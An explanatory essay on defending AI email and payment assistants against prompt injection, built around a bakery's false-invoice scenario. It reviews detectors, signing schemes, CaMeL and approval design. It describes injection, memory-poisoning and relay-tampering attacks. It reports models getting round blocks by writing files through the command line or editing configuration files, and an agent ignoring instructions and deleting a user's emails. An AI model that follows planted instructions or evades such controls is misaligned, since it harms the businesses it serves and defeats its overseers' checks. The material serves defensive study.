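The top row resembles many research tests, and the bottom row may be closer to an ordinary inbox. Nobody knows the true rate for a business like the bakery, and it will vary between companies and over time. ShieldNet's published figures imply a detection rate of about 99% in its own test, and more than 99.9% of its alarms in that test were real. If only one recording in 100,000 were malicious, about 0.1% of its alarms would be real.

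Precision is also low when attacks are much more common. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that at a base rate of 2%, one of their detectors would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 7.6%. Its AUROC was 0.879, which is normally a decent result. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

Combining detectors doesn't necessarily help. The contest's combined defence flagged an email if any detector did, which caught more attacks but raised the false positive rate to 10%. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attack would get through if either missed it. False alarms would also fall by less if both detectors tended to make mistakes on the same emails, such as polite requests to forward a report.

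Low precision matters less if alarms take almost no work to check. When an alarm only makes software compare an account number with the mill's usual one, 10,000 false alarms are no great problem, but they would be if a person had to read each email.

### How many alarms can people check?

An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm needs 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to check 10,000 alarms and find the nine or ten attacks among them. Security teams already have more alarms than they can handle. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites estimates that a typical company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alarms a week, or about 100 an hour around the clock, and that more than half are false. It adds that some studies put the share at 60–80%.

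*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, cites a much worse figure from one large organisation, where measurements linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to real attacks. The estimates probably count different things, since an alert can correctly report an unusual login that isn't part of an attack. They also come from ordinary computer security, so they are only a rough guide to detectors for AI assistants.

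According to the survey, alert fatigue occurs when false alarms or uninvestigated alerts exceed what a team can tolerate. The survey traces the underlying arithmetic to Stefan Axelsson, who warned more than two decades ago that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when attacks are rare.

The bakery has a bookkeeper rather than analysts to check alerts. If it receives 50 emails a day, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will give her a false alarm about every other day. At 10 attacks per million messages, a real attack will arrive about once every five and a half years. By then she will have dismissed roughly 1,000 false alarms, and she may well dismiss the real one too.

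### What happens when the attacker tries again

A detection rate of 95% leaves a 5% chance of missing each attack. If an attacker makes 50 attempts and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets past the detector is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A detector that stops 19 attacks out of 20 will probably miss at least one from a persistent attacker, who needs only one to succeed. An email that gets past the detector still has to make the model act on it.

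Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same email 50 times will usually produce the same verdict each time, so an attacker who changes nothing may never get through. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and a wording that works once will probably work again.

Repetition also gives the defender more evidence. On average, 50 attempts trigger between 47 and 48 alarms, but these help only if the software connects them. The detectors that Shire and Kim tested store nothing between requests, so they treat a sender's fiftieth attempt like the first.

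The mail system could instead count alarms by sender and block an address once its alarms reach a limit. The table compares an attacker who makes up to 50 attempts with an honest supplier who sends 50 emails. It assumes independent results, a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Rule | Chance that the attacker gets at least one email through | Chance that the honest supplier is blocked |
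|---|---|---|
| Block only the flagged email | 92% | 0% |
| Block the sender after 1 alarm | 5% | 39% |
| Block the sender after 3 alarms | 14% | 1.4% |
| Block the sender after 5 alarms | 23% | 0.015% |

The limit of five alarms looks most sensible for the bakery. It cuts the attacker's chance from 92% to 23% and blocks only about one honest supplier in 7,000. Linking also makes alarms more trustworthy. If 10 senders in a million are attackers and everyone sends up to 50 emails, about 6% of blocked senders are attackers, whereas only about 0.1% of alarms about single emails are real.

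These figures are optimistic for honest senders, because false alarms tend to come in groups. The mill's invoices all use the same template, so a detector that flags one will probably flag the next. The bookkeeper would need a way to unblock the mill without exempting everything it sends from checks.

Security teams use a similar method called risk-based alerting, which adds up small signs of trouble from the same user or computer before raising an alarm. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) examines whether it can reduce the burden on analysts.

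The defenders in the email contest did not have this advantage, because the rules let teams fail as often as they liked. Successful teams needed 506 attempts on average against the LLM judge, and a real mail provider could have blocked many of these teams long before that. But a fraudster who practises on his own copy of the assistant triggers no alarms at the bakery, and he can send each email from a new address.

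The mail system therefore has to link messages by more than the sender. The blocklist in the contest's second phase matched new emails to paraphrases of old attacks. A provider with many customers can also notice when similar emails reach several bakeries, even if each bakery receives only one. CAITLYN can share new attacks between its users, but Liang and colleagues turned this off by default to protect privacy. They also require experts to review what users submit, because an attacker could submit false examples to make everyone's detector block harmless mail.

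For invoice fraud, the most useful link may be the account that receives the money. A fraudster can easily change the sender and wording for every email, but opening a new bank account each time is much harder.

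## When can software prove that a message is unaltered?

Software can prove that a message is unaltered if its author signed it and the recipient already has a trustworthy copy of the key for checking the signature. Unlike a detector, this check doesn't depend on what the message looks like, so it works as well on a changed account number as on a block of malicious code. But it covers only what the author signed and can't show that the content is true.

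### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. If someone changes 3302 to 8159 in the flour mill's invoice, the digest changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different invoice with the same digest.

A digest alone doesn't protect the bakery, because anyone can calculate one. If the mill sent the invoice and its digest together, an attacker could change the account number, calculate a new digest and replace the old one.

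A digital signature prevents this. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriRouter*, describe the standard method. The mill generates a pair of keys, keeps the secret key sk and publishes the public key pk. It then calculates the digest d of its message m and uses the secret key to produce a signature σ:

d = H(m)

σ = Sign_sk(d)

The bakery's software calculates the digest d of the invoice it received and runs Verify_pk(d, σ), which returns 1 if the signature matches the digest and 0 if it doesn't. If the attacker changes the account number, the old signature no longer matches, and the attacker can't make a new one without the secret key.

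The bakery still has to get the right public key. An attacker can forge messages from the mill if he convinces the bakery that his own public key is the mill's, or if he steals the mill's secret key.

### What a signed email proves

Email already has signatures of this kind. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a domain's owner take some responsibility for a message. The mill's mail server puts the message into a standard form, chooses which header fields to sign (such as the sender and subject), and calculates a signature that covers those fields and the body. The bakery's server looks up the public key through the mill's domain and uses it to check the signature.

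Ordinary mail servers pass a message on without changing its content, so its signature stays valid. Mailing lists often break the signature because they reformat messages before reposting them (Kucherawy, 2011, *DKIM and Mailing Lists*). A bakers' association that adds a footer to every message can invalidate the mill's signature without any bad intent. A failed check therefore doesn't prove an attack, and a bakery that rejected every message that failed would lose some legitimate mail.

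DKIM also does not protect the delivery address, according to IETF's *Domain Keys Identified Mail (dkim) Internet Drafts*. A spammer with an account at a respected mail provider can send one message to an accomplice, who can then send the signed copy to thousands of other people without invalidating the signature.

*DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (IETF, 2026) describes a successor, DKIM2, that would tie the sender's and recipient's delivery addresses to the signature at every hop. The DKIM2 specification, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), was still a working draft on November 1, 2026.

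Even a perfect email signature wouldn't stop most of the attacks on the bakery. Like other checks on the sender, it lets through a fraudster who uses his own domain or has broken into the mill's mailbox. An email with hidden instructions to an AI assistant also gets a valid signature, because the server signs the body whatever it contains. And once the bakery's server has checked the email, DKIM doesn't protect the assistant's summary or its stored notes.

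### How sign-c protects an action

Luo and colleagues propose a scheme called sign-c to stop a relay from changing a model's instructions. A gateway program on the provider's side signs the model's answers, and a small "shim" program on the user's computer checks them before the agent acts. The relay sits between the two programs.

The gateway first reduces the answer to its action fields. These are the reason the model stopped writing and the tool calls in their original order, each with its identifier, name and arguments. The gateway then puts them into a standard form, κ(c), because an honest relay may reorder the fields or change the spacing, and a signature over the exact characters would fail after either change.

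Next, the gateway ties the action to its context:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s identifies the session, t the turn in the conversation, and q the user's request. Without the session and turn, a relay could save a signed instruction to pay the mill £4,200 and deliver it again a week later. Including the request stops the relay from attaching a genuine answer to a different question.

The gateway signs b and sends the signature with the answer. The shim recalculates b from the request it sent and the action it received. If the signature isn't valid for the recalculated b, the shim discards the answer, and the payment software never receives the instruction. The shim also signs outgoing requests so the gateway can detect whether the relay has altered them.

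A relay could try to evade the signature check by deleting the signature and making it look as if the provider doesn't sign its answers. To detect this, the shim must already have the provider's key and a record that the provider signs. The shim can fetch both directly from the provider's website, or the developer can build them in. This is called pinning the key. The shim then treats a missing signature as a failure, so the relay can only forward the genuine action or deliver nothing, which the user will notice. Pinning fails if the relay also supplies the shim, because it could supply one with a false key.

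In the researchers' own tests, sign-c rejected every tampered response and accepted every genuine one, including 694 from AgentDojo. Sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took to answer. If the model took only one second, the delay would be about 0.3% of the response time.

The perfect rejection rate is less surprising than it would be for a detector, because it follows from the mathematics if the code has no bugs. The lack of false rejections is harder to guarantee. Zero errors in 694 answers is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%, and the relay in these tests only reordered fields and changed spacing. Luo and colleagues didn't test answers that a relay reassembles from a stream or converts from one provider's format to another's. This is a serious gap, because conversion is one of the main reasons to use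 a relay.

The assistant also completed fewer AgentDojo tasks with sign-c, 80.9% on average compared with 87.2% without any attack or defence. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### The summary remains unsigned

The main weakness of sign-c for AI-mediated communication is that it doesn't sign prose. The table shows how this affects an assistant that reads and sends mail.

| What the relay alters | Does sign-c detect it? |
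|---|---|
| Account number in an instruction to the payment software | Yes |
| Body of an email that the assistant sends with a mail tool | Yes, because the body is an argument of the tool call |
| Summary that the bookkeeper reads | No |
| Translation or draft reply shown in the chat window | No |
| Explanation shown beside a request for approval | No |

A relay could leave the signed action unchanged and alter the account number only in the summary. If the bookkeeper then made the payment herself, sign-c would have nothing to reject. A developer could partly fix this by having the model deliver its summary as the argument of a tool call, which the scheme would cover. Agents that run code written in the body of an answer have a similar problem, and Luo and colleagues say the standard form would need to be extended to cover them.

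They left prose out because signing it made the shim reject every response that a relay had reformatted. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) tries to solve this by signing the whole answer as structured data, so that spacing and field order don't matter. An intermediary that is allowed to change the text, for example to remove personal details, adds a signed receipt linking the digests of the old and new versions. The user's software must decide which intermediaries to trust, and a valid receipt doesn't show that the change was reasonable.

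AEX also covers answers that arrive in pieces. It calculates a digest Hᵢ for each piece and combines it with the result so far:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two strings. Because every result depends on all the earlier ones, removing or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the provider signs. The software can also tell if a relay cuts off the end of an answer, such as a warning that the mill's account number has recently changed. So far, Guan has tested AEX only in a local simulation.

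These signatures don't help if a malicious email makes the model itself produce the false account number. The provider will sign that answer like any other, and the bakery's software will correctly report that nobody changed it on the way. Guan also notes that a signature doesn't prove that the provider added no hidden instructions or that a particular model wrote the answer.

### A relay that its operator can't read

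*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a way to protect the whole answer without the provider's help. The part of the relay that handles messages runs in an enclave, a section of the computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including software run by the computer's owner. The processor's manufacturer provides a way to sign a digest of the program in the enclave. The user's software sends the request only if this digest matches the one it expects.

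The program in the enclave passes on every answer unchanged, so this design protects the bookkeeper's summary as well as the payment instruction. The program has 851 lines of code, few enough for an outsider to inspect, and adds about six milliseconds per request. The operator can still choose which account to use and bill the customer.

The digest proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe, so somebody has to read the code. The design also depends on the hardware, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the processor's isolation might be able to read the messages.

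Some relays choose the model themselves and add private instructions to the request, so a signed answer doesn't show whether they kept their promises. In a scheme by Yao and colleagues, the provider signs the answer and the relay supplies zero-knowledge proofs, which show that the relay followed agreed rules without revealing its private data. This adds about 4.1 seconds per answer if the relay chooses a model each time, but 0.11 seconds per turn if it keeps the same model throughout a session.

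### Comparing copies from several routes

AI agents that belong to different companies may not have each other's keys. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check their messages without keys. The sender transmits each message over several routes, such as different gateways, and the recipient compares the copies that arrive.

MIRROR uses an odd number of routes, k = 2t + 1. The full message and its digest go over t + 1 routes, and the other t carry only the digest, which saves bandwidth. The recipient accepts a message only if more than half of all k routes deliver the same digest, so at least three out of five. A route that delivers nothing still counts towards the total, so an attacker can't create a majority by blocking honest routes.

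An attacker who controls one route can change the message and calculate a matching digest, so only the vote can reveal the change, because that digest will differ from the majority's.

Lun and colleagues tested MIRROR with five routes against their own version of Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack that rewrites messages on their way to an agent. The attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two routes, and always succeeded with three or more. They rightly treat this as a check that the software works, since the result follows from the voting rule. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on one set of programming tasks and 100% on another. MIRROR reduced both rates to zero without using more tokens. A language model that inspected the messages used 35 times as many tokens as the unprotected system, and in other tests it blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs.

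These tests say little about real networks, because all the routes shared one backend. To see why independence matters, suppose an attacker controls each of three routes with probability p = 0.1, and that the routes are independent. The probability that he controls at least two is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

So voting cuts the risk from 10% to 2.8%. But suppose all the routes depend on one cloud company, which the attacker breaks into with probability 0.05. The table adjusts the other risks so that each route's total risk is still 0.1.

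| Number of routes | Independent routes | Half of each route's risk comes from the shared company | All of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.100 |

With the shared company, adding routes cannot bring the risk below 0.05. Lun and colleagues therefore recommend that no single provider, region or organisation carry a majority of the routes. Five routes split two, two and one among three providers would survive an attack on any one provider. The advice is good, but it is hard to follow if two of the providers secretly rent the same servers.

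Ordinary faults count towards the same limit as attacks. If an attacker controls one of five routes, the system can tolerate one other broken route but not two. Adding routes also reduces privacy. With five routes, three carry the full message, so the probability that an attacker can read it rises from 10% to about 27% if the routes are independent.

MIRROR doesn't solve the bakery's problem with its relay, because the sender has to transmit identical copies, and three relays that put the same question to a model would probably return differently worded answers. It also can't correct a number that was already false when the reader agent sent it. Lun and colleagues accept that signatures are the better choice wherever the keys already exist, since they can expose tampering on a single route.

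### Signed media and public logs

The best-known provenance standard for images, sound and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Files that use it carry a signed record of how they were made and edited, with a digest that ties the record to the content. OpenAI began adding these records to images from its DALL·E 3 model in February 2024. Guan notes that C2PA covers the history of media files, not live exchanges with a model. The record on a scanned invoice would not cover an AI assistant's summary of it. A missing record also proves little, because screenshots do not preserve the record and many genuine files never had one.

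A transparency log is an append-only log that outsiders can check. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that readers can get a short proof that the log contains a particular entry, and another that today's log extends yesterday's. These proofs also stop the operator from showing different versions to different people.

A user's own log of answers from a relay contains only what the relay delivered. If the provider published a log with a digest of each answer it sent, the user could check the delivered answers against those digests and detect any change. The user would need to reach the provider's log without going through the relay, and check it before the payment went out. The log would also need to protect privacy, since an outsider could guess a short answer and test the guess against its digest.

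In AI, such logs have been used more to record software than answers. Apple keeps a public log of the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which process some AI requests from its devices. A device sends its request only to servers running software in that log. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* also uses a log to record its relay's code.

### Who has a reason to sign?

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that no model provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the model and the user. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* reports that OpenAI doesn't sign its API responses, and that Anthropic signs blocks of its models' extended thinking but not their text or tool calls. Airia is a software vendor with an interest in the subject, but its account fits what Liu and colleagues found.

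A provider could adopt sign-c alone, but a user could not, because the shim has nothing to check until someone signs the answers. Luo and colleagues write that either could adopt it alone. In their tests, they ran the signing gateway themselves.

Signing would add little overhead for providers. Luo and colleagues suggest putting the signature in one extra line of the response's header, and Yao and colleagues measured an average of 3.84 milliseconds for their version. Signing would also protect a provider's reputation. Without a signature, a customer who gets a bad answer through a relay can't tell whether the relay or the model caused it, and may blame the model.

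Providers may still hesitate to sign their responses, because signatures would make unauthorised resellers safer to use. A company that wants customers in unsupported countries to stop buying access through relays has little reason to guarantee that those relays deliver its answers unaltered.

Dishonest relay operators have reasons to resist running an inspected program in an enclave. Yao and colleagues mention substituting cheaper models, favouring affiliated ones and inserting sponsored content. An honest operator could use such a program to show customers that it differs from other operators. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* proposes introducing these protections in phases, each of which immediately benefits adopters, and demonstrates a version that works with LiteLLM.

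People who buy discounted access from an anonymous reseller seem unlikely to demand any of this. Companies that run their own gateways are better placed to start. They can ask for signatures when they negotiate a contract with the provider, install the shim on every employee's computer, and get the public key without relying on the gateway.

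## Which deployment rules limit the damage when detection fails?

Once a malicious email gets past the detectors, the damage depends on what the assistant can do and what other software checks before it acts. A bakery's assistant that can pay anyone is far more dangerous than one that can pay only suppliers on a fixed list, even if both run on the same model. The most useful rules limit the assistant's actions or compare important details with records that the attacker can't change, so they work even when nobody recognises the attack. They also make the assistant less useful, sometimes much less.

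### Before release

The bakery should start by listing everyone who can put text in front of the model. That includes anyone who has the bakery's email address, sends a calendar invitation, edits a shared file or has access to the assistant's notes. The list won't stop an attack by itself, but it may reveal a forgotten route, such as invitations that skip the mail filter. It won't reveal that a fraudster has broken into the flour mill's mailbox, because the mill belongs on the list anyway. The work takes a few hours, and someone has to repeat it whenever the bakery connects a new service.

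The list is also the basis for setting permissions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't order payments from the bakery's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

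Next, the bakery or its software supplier should test the assistant with an adaptive attacker and count forbidden results, such as money reaching the wrong account, however they happen. An adaptive attacker can find wording that a fixed set of attacks would miss, as MemGhost did. The test can't cover methods that nobody has invented yet, and thorough testing is expensive. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

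The bakery can then introduce the assistant in stages. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and wider privileges. The bakery's assistant might only summarise mail in the first month, draft replies in the second and prepare payments for the bookkeeper in the third. After that, it could pay known suppliers by itself, up to a limit.

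The bakery needs to write down stopping criteria for each stage in advance, since it is easy to excuse a problem after it happens. For example, the assistant could go back a stage if it prepares a payment that doesn't match the invoice or saves a note that nobody can trace to a source.

Staged release limits the harm from mistakes that show up quickly, but it is a poor test for rare attacks. If the bakery gets 50 emails a day and 10 in a million are attacks, a 30-day trial has only about a 1.5% chance of including one. The bakery should therefore send itself harmless test attacks during each stage. Staged release also means the assistant does less than it could for several months.

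### Limits on what a message can do

Software can clean each email so that the model receives only the text a person would see. This stops instructions in white or tiny letters, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, whose instructions were visible and politely worded. It also removes useful hidden text, such as descriptions of images for blind readers. Blocking known phrases is a weaker kind of cleaning because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, as David C warns.

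The bakery can also separate reading from acting. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form with the supplier, the amount and the account number. If the email contains an instruction to forward the customer list, this model can't carry it out, and the form has no field for passing it on. But the form does have a field for the account number, so a false one can still get through. The bakery also pays for an extra model call and loses anything the form leaves out, such as the mill's remark that half the flour will arrive next week.

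Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its work requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, illustrates the danger of giving more. In its example, a company gives its purchasing agent broad access to money, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

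Narrower permissions would limit what this attacker could do. The guidance also warns against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Least privilege doesn't prevent a false summary, and it leaves the bookkeeper more work to do herself.

Restricting outgoing links and recipients makes it harder to steal data, though the EchoLeak attack got past such a restriction through an approved Microsoft service. Email needs its own restriction because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes, an injection can put sensitive data into a plausible message when software is allowed to send mail. A list of approved recipients would stop mail to a stranger but not to a customer whose account the attacker has taken over. The bookkeeper would also have to approve every new customer's address.

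The software can ask the bookkeeper to confirm each new stored note and show her the email it came from. This would expose MemGhost, which relies on the assistant saving a note without telling anyone. Confirmation wouldn't stop an intruder who writes directly to the database, and the bookkeeper might still approve a plausible false note. When the assistant checks mail in the background, new notes would have to wait until she is back at her desk.

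### How CaMeL keeps an email from choosing actions

CaMeL is a stricter way of separating reading from acting, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models and an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs a program step by step. Suppose the bookkeeper asks it to pay the mill's latest invoice. One model, the planner, sees her request and a description of the available tools, but none of her email. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

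```
email = find_latest_email(sender="flour mill")
invoice = quarantined_model(email, "amount and account number")
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The interpreter fetches the email without showing it to the planner. It then gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the amount and the account number. Finally, the interpreter makes the payment.

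If the email contains a hidden order to send the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey, but the program has no step that sends anything. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The user's request and other trusted information determine every possible sequence of actions before any model reads the untrusted text.

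The attacker can still change a value. If the email leads the quarantined model to return the account ending in 8159 instead of 3302, the program pays the wrong account while following its plan exactly. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits its labels. In a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a recipient's address keeps its "untrusted" label after the quarantined model extracts it from an email.

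Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the developer has written. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a rule for payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means that the rule holds at every point in every possible run, so the software must never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source.

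This rule would stop the fraud, but it would also stop every genuine invoice, because the mill's real account number and price arrive by email too. A label shows where a number came from, so it can't distinguish 3302 from 8159 when both came by email. For the rule to work, the bakery would have to take the account number from its own supplier list and have someone confirm the amount. Most of the protection against a false account number would then come from the list. The rule doesn't apply when the bookkeeper only asks for a summary, so the false number can still appear on her screen.

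### CaMeL's results and costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. But when Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each agent in a group, the agents completed fewer of the 112 industrial maintenance tasks. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

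Most failures happened because the planner had to write the whole program before it saw any data. If the mill's email says the price is in an attachment, an ordinary assistant can open the attachment, but CaMeL can only if the planner anticipated it. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in *ToolFence* (2026), which compared several defences. It has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after errors, and call the quarantined model for untrusted data.

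Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security by adapting AgentDojo for groups of agents and running 949 attacks on each model in each setting. They also tested their own extension, multi-CaMeL. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
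| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more resistant to attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so on this test CaMeL would have added drawbacks with no measurable benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because adaptive attackers in a large contest succeeded against every leading model tested. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may partly reflect incompetence, since it completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks.

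The few attacks that beat CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, an orchestrator agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The orchestrator treated the instruction as untrusted data, but then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

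Multi-CaMeL prevents this by splitting each request into a message, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it can't read. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the message. On the maintenance tasks, performance fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

None of these tests included rules about labels, so they show whether planted text could add an action but not whether CaMeL would stop a false account number. Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing actions runs. If the program pays urgent invoices today and holds the rest until Friday, a fraudster can get paid today by writing "urgent" on an invoice. Because of gaps in its tracking, the interpreter can also leave a value labelled as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it.

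CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs, which can enforce an order of events, such as a supplier check before every payment. If the program breaks a rule, the planner gets an explanation and can try again before any tool runs. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

### A block must cover every route

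An agent that meets a block may look for another way to do the same thing. Han recorded this in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (October 2026), a study of three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each running on five Chinese models. The attacker, another agent with permission to send tasks to the target, tried to make the target install a program that would let the attacker steal files.

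Han recorded the traffic between each agent program and its model, so the study could show where each of 900 attacks stopped. An ordinary success rate doesn't show whether the model refused an attack or the surrounding software blocked it.

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
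| The model carried out the attack, but the agent program blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

In the 325 cases where the model fully complied, the agent program blocked only about a quarter of the attacks. One reason is that the model sometimes got around a block, as the recordings show. When Hermes stopped the model from writing a file with one tool, the model wrote it through the command line. When OpenClaw blocked a command, the model edited the configuration file directly. Blocking can still work well. In one set of 20 attacks, the model behind OpenClaw complied at least partly every time, but none of the attacks succeeded.

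For the bakery, this means a check inside the assistant's payment tool isn't enough, because the assistant might also be able to open the bank's website in a browser, add the false account to the supplier list, or email the bakery's accountant and ask him to pay. The check should be on the bank account itself, where most of these routes end. Only the bookkeeper should be able to add a payee, using a login the assistant can't use, and the accountant should follow the same rule.

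The study also found that warnings help. The agent program Hermes includes a warning to its model that messages from other agents come from an untrusted source. With that warning, one attack failed in all 20 attempts against a particular model. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, the attack succeeded 60% of the time. Han chose this attack and model because the agent programs differed most on them, so the average benefit is probably smaller.

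In a November follow-up, *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) tested warnings when the assistant's memory was also false. Agents were given a malicious tool disguised as a status check. A warning to inspect the tool's code before using it, and otherwise to refuse, reduced the share of cases in which the model went along with the attack from 90.6% to 9.4%. Adding a planted memory that the user had already approved the tool raised the share to 61.7%. Telling the model that old records are unverified and can't authorise anything lowered it to 4.4%. These are large reductions for a few sentences of text, but the effect varied between models, and Han doesn't consider warnings a substitute for permissions.

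### What a person's approval is worth

Requiring approval for serious actions works only if somebody reads the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied how software practitioners handle permission requests from AI agents, and 47.7% of its survey respondents believed they read the requests carefully. The true share may be lower, since people tend to describe themselves favourably in surveys. One participant said it was impossible to go through all the requests.

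The study also cites a figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. This is consistent with approving by habit but doesn't prove it, because most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. A better test would measure how often people approve requests they should refuse. If people rejected 7% of requests at random, they would also approve about 93% of the malicious ones.

Careful reading doesn't help if the request is false. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites research on people approving a summary that doesn't match what the software then does, and on agent software that has attached a person's approval to a different action. Suppose a compromised assistant tells the bookkeeper that it will pay the mill's usual account. However carefully she reads that sentence, she won't learn that the payment goes to 8159 instead. The assistant's explanation is weak evidence because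 the attacker may have written it.

The payment software should therefore create the approval screen from the exact instruction it will carry out. The screen should show the full account number and state whether the bakery has paid that account before, and the software should require a new approval if anything changes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly recommends tying the review to the exact action and making every claim on the screen checkable. The software should also prevent the assistant from pressing the approval button, because planted text on web pages can lead browser agents to press such buttons.

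Approving actions one at a time can miss a harmful combination. The bookkeeper might approve a routine update to the supplier list on Monday and a payment to a supplier on that list on Friday. Each request looks harmless, but together they send £4,200 to a fraudster. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also recommends that the screen show the combined consequence. On Friday, the payment software could show that the bakery added this account four days ago and has never paid it.

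The bakery can ask for approval only when a payee is new, an amount is unusual or data leaves the company. The bookkeeper would then have fewer requests and more time for each one, but urgent payments would wait when she is on holiday.

### The invoice and the new bank details

The bakery's strongest rule is to pay only accounts on its supplier list, which it keeps separate from the assistant's notes and which the assistant can't edit. The table shows how the list affects the attacks on the mill's invoice.

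| Where the false account number appears | What the list does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming invoice | Blocks the payment | The attacker inflates the amount instead |
| Assistant's stored notes | Blocks the payment | Someone with access to the list changes it |
| Model's answer, altered by a relay | Blocks the payment, if the check runs on the bakery's own systems | The bookkeeper adds the false account by hand after reading the altered summary |
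| Message between two agents | Blocks the payment | The altered message inflates the amount instead |
| Email announcing new bank details | Blocks the payment until someone updates the list | The bookkeeper updates it without checking |

The list is simple and doesn't need a model, but it can't show whether the mill has changed banks. To find out, the bookkeeper should phone the mill on a number from an old contract, never one from the email or the assistant. She should ask someone there to read out the new account number, then compare it with the one in the email before she changes the list.

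The call stops a fraudster who has broken into the mill's mailbox, even though his emails carry the mill's valid signature. It wouldn't stop a dishonest employee at the mill or an attacker who can alter the call itself. The call takes a few minutes and may delay one payment by a day, but this is a small burden because suppliers seldom change banks.

### After an alarm

Suppose that on April 10 the bookkeeper finds the false account number in the assistant's notes. She should stop the assistant with a control outside it, since it may not obey an order to stop. Engadget mentions that OpenClaw ignored instructions and deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. Stopping the assistant prevents further payments but doesn't recover money already sent. If the alarm is false, the bakery loses a day or so of the assistant's help, so the staff need to know how to work without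 it.

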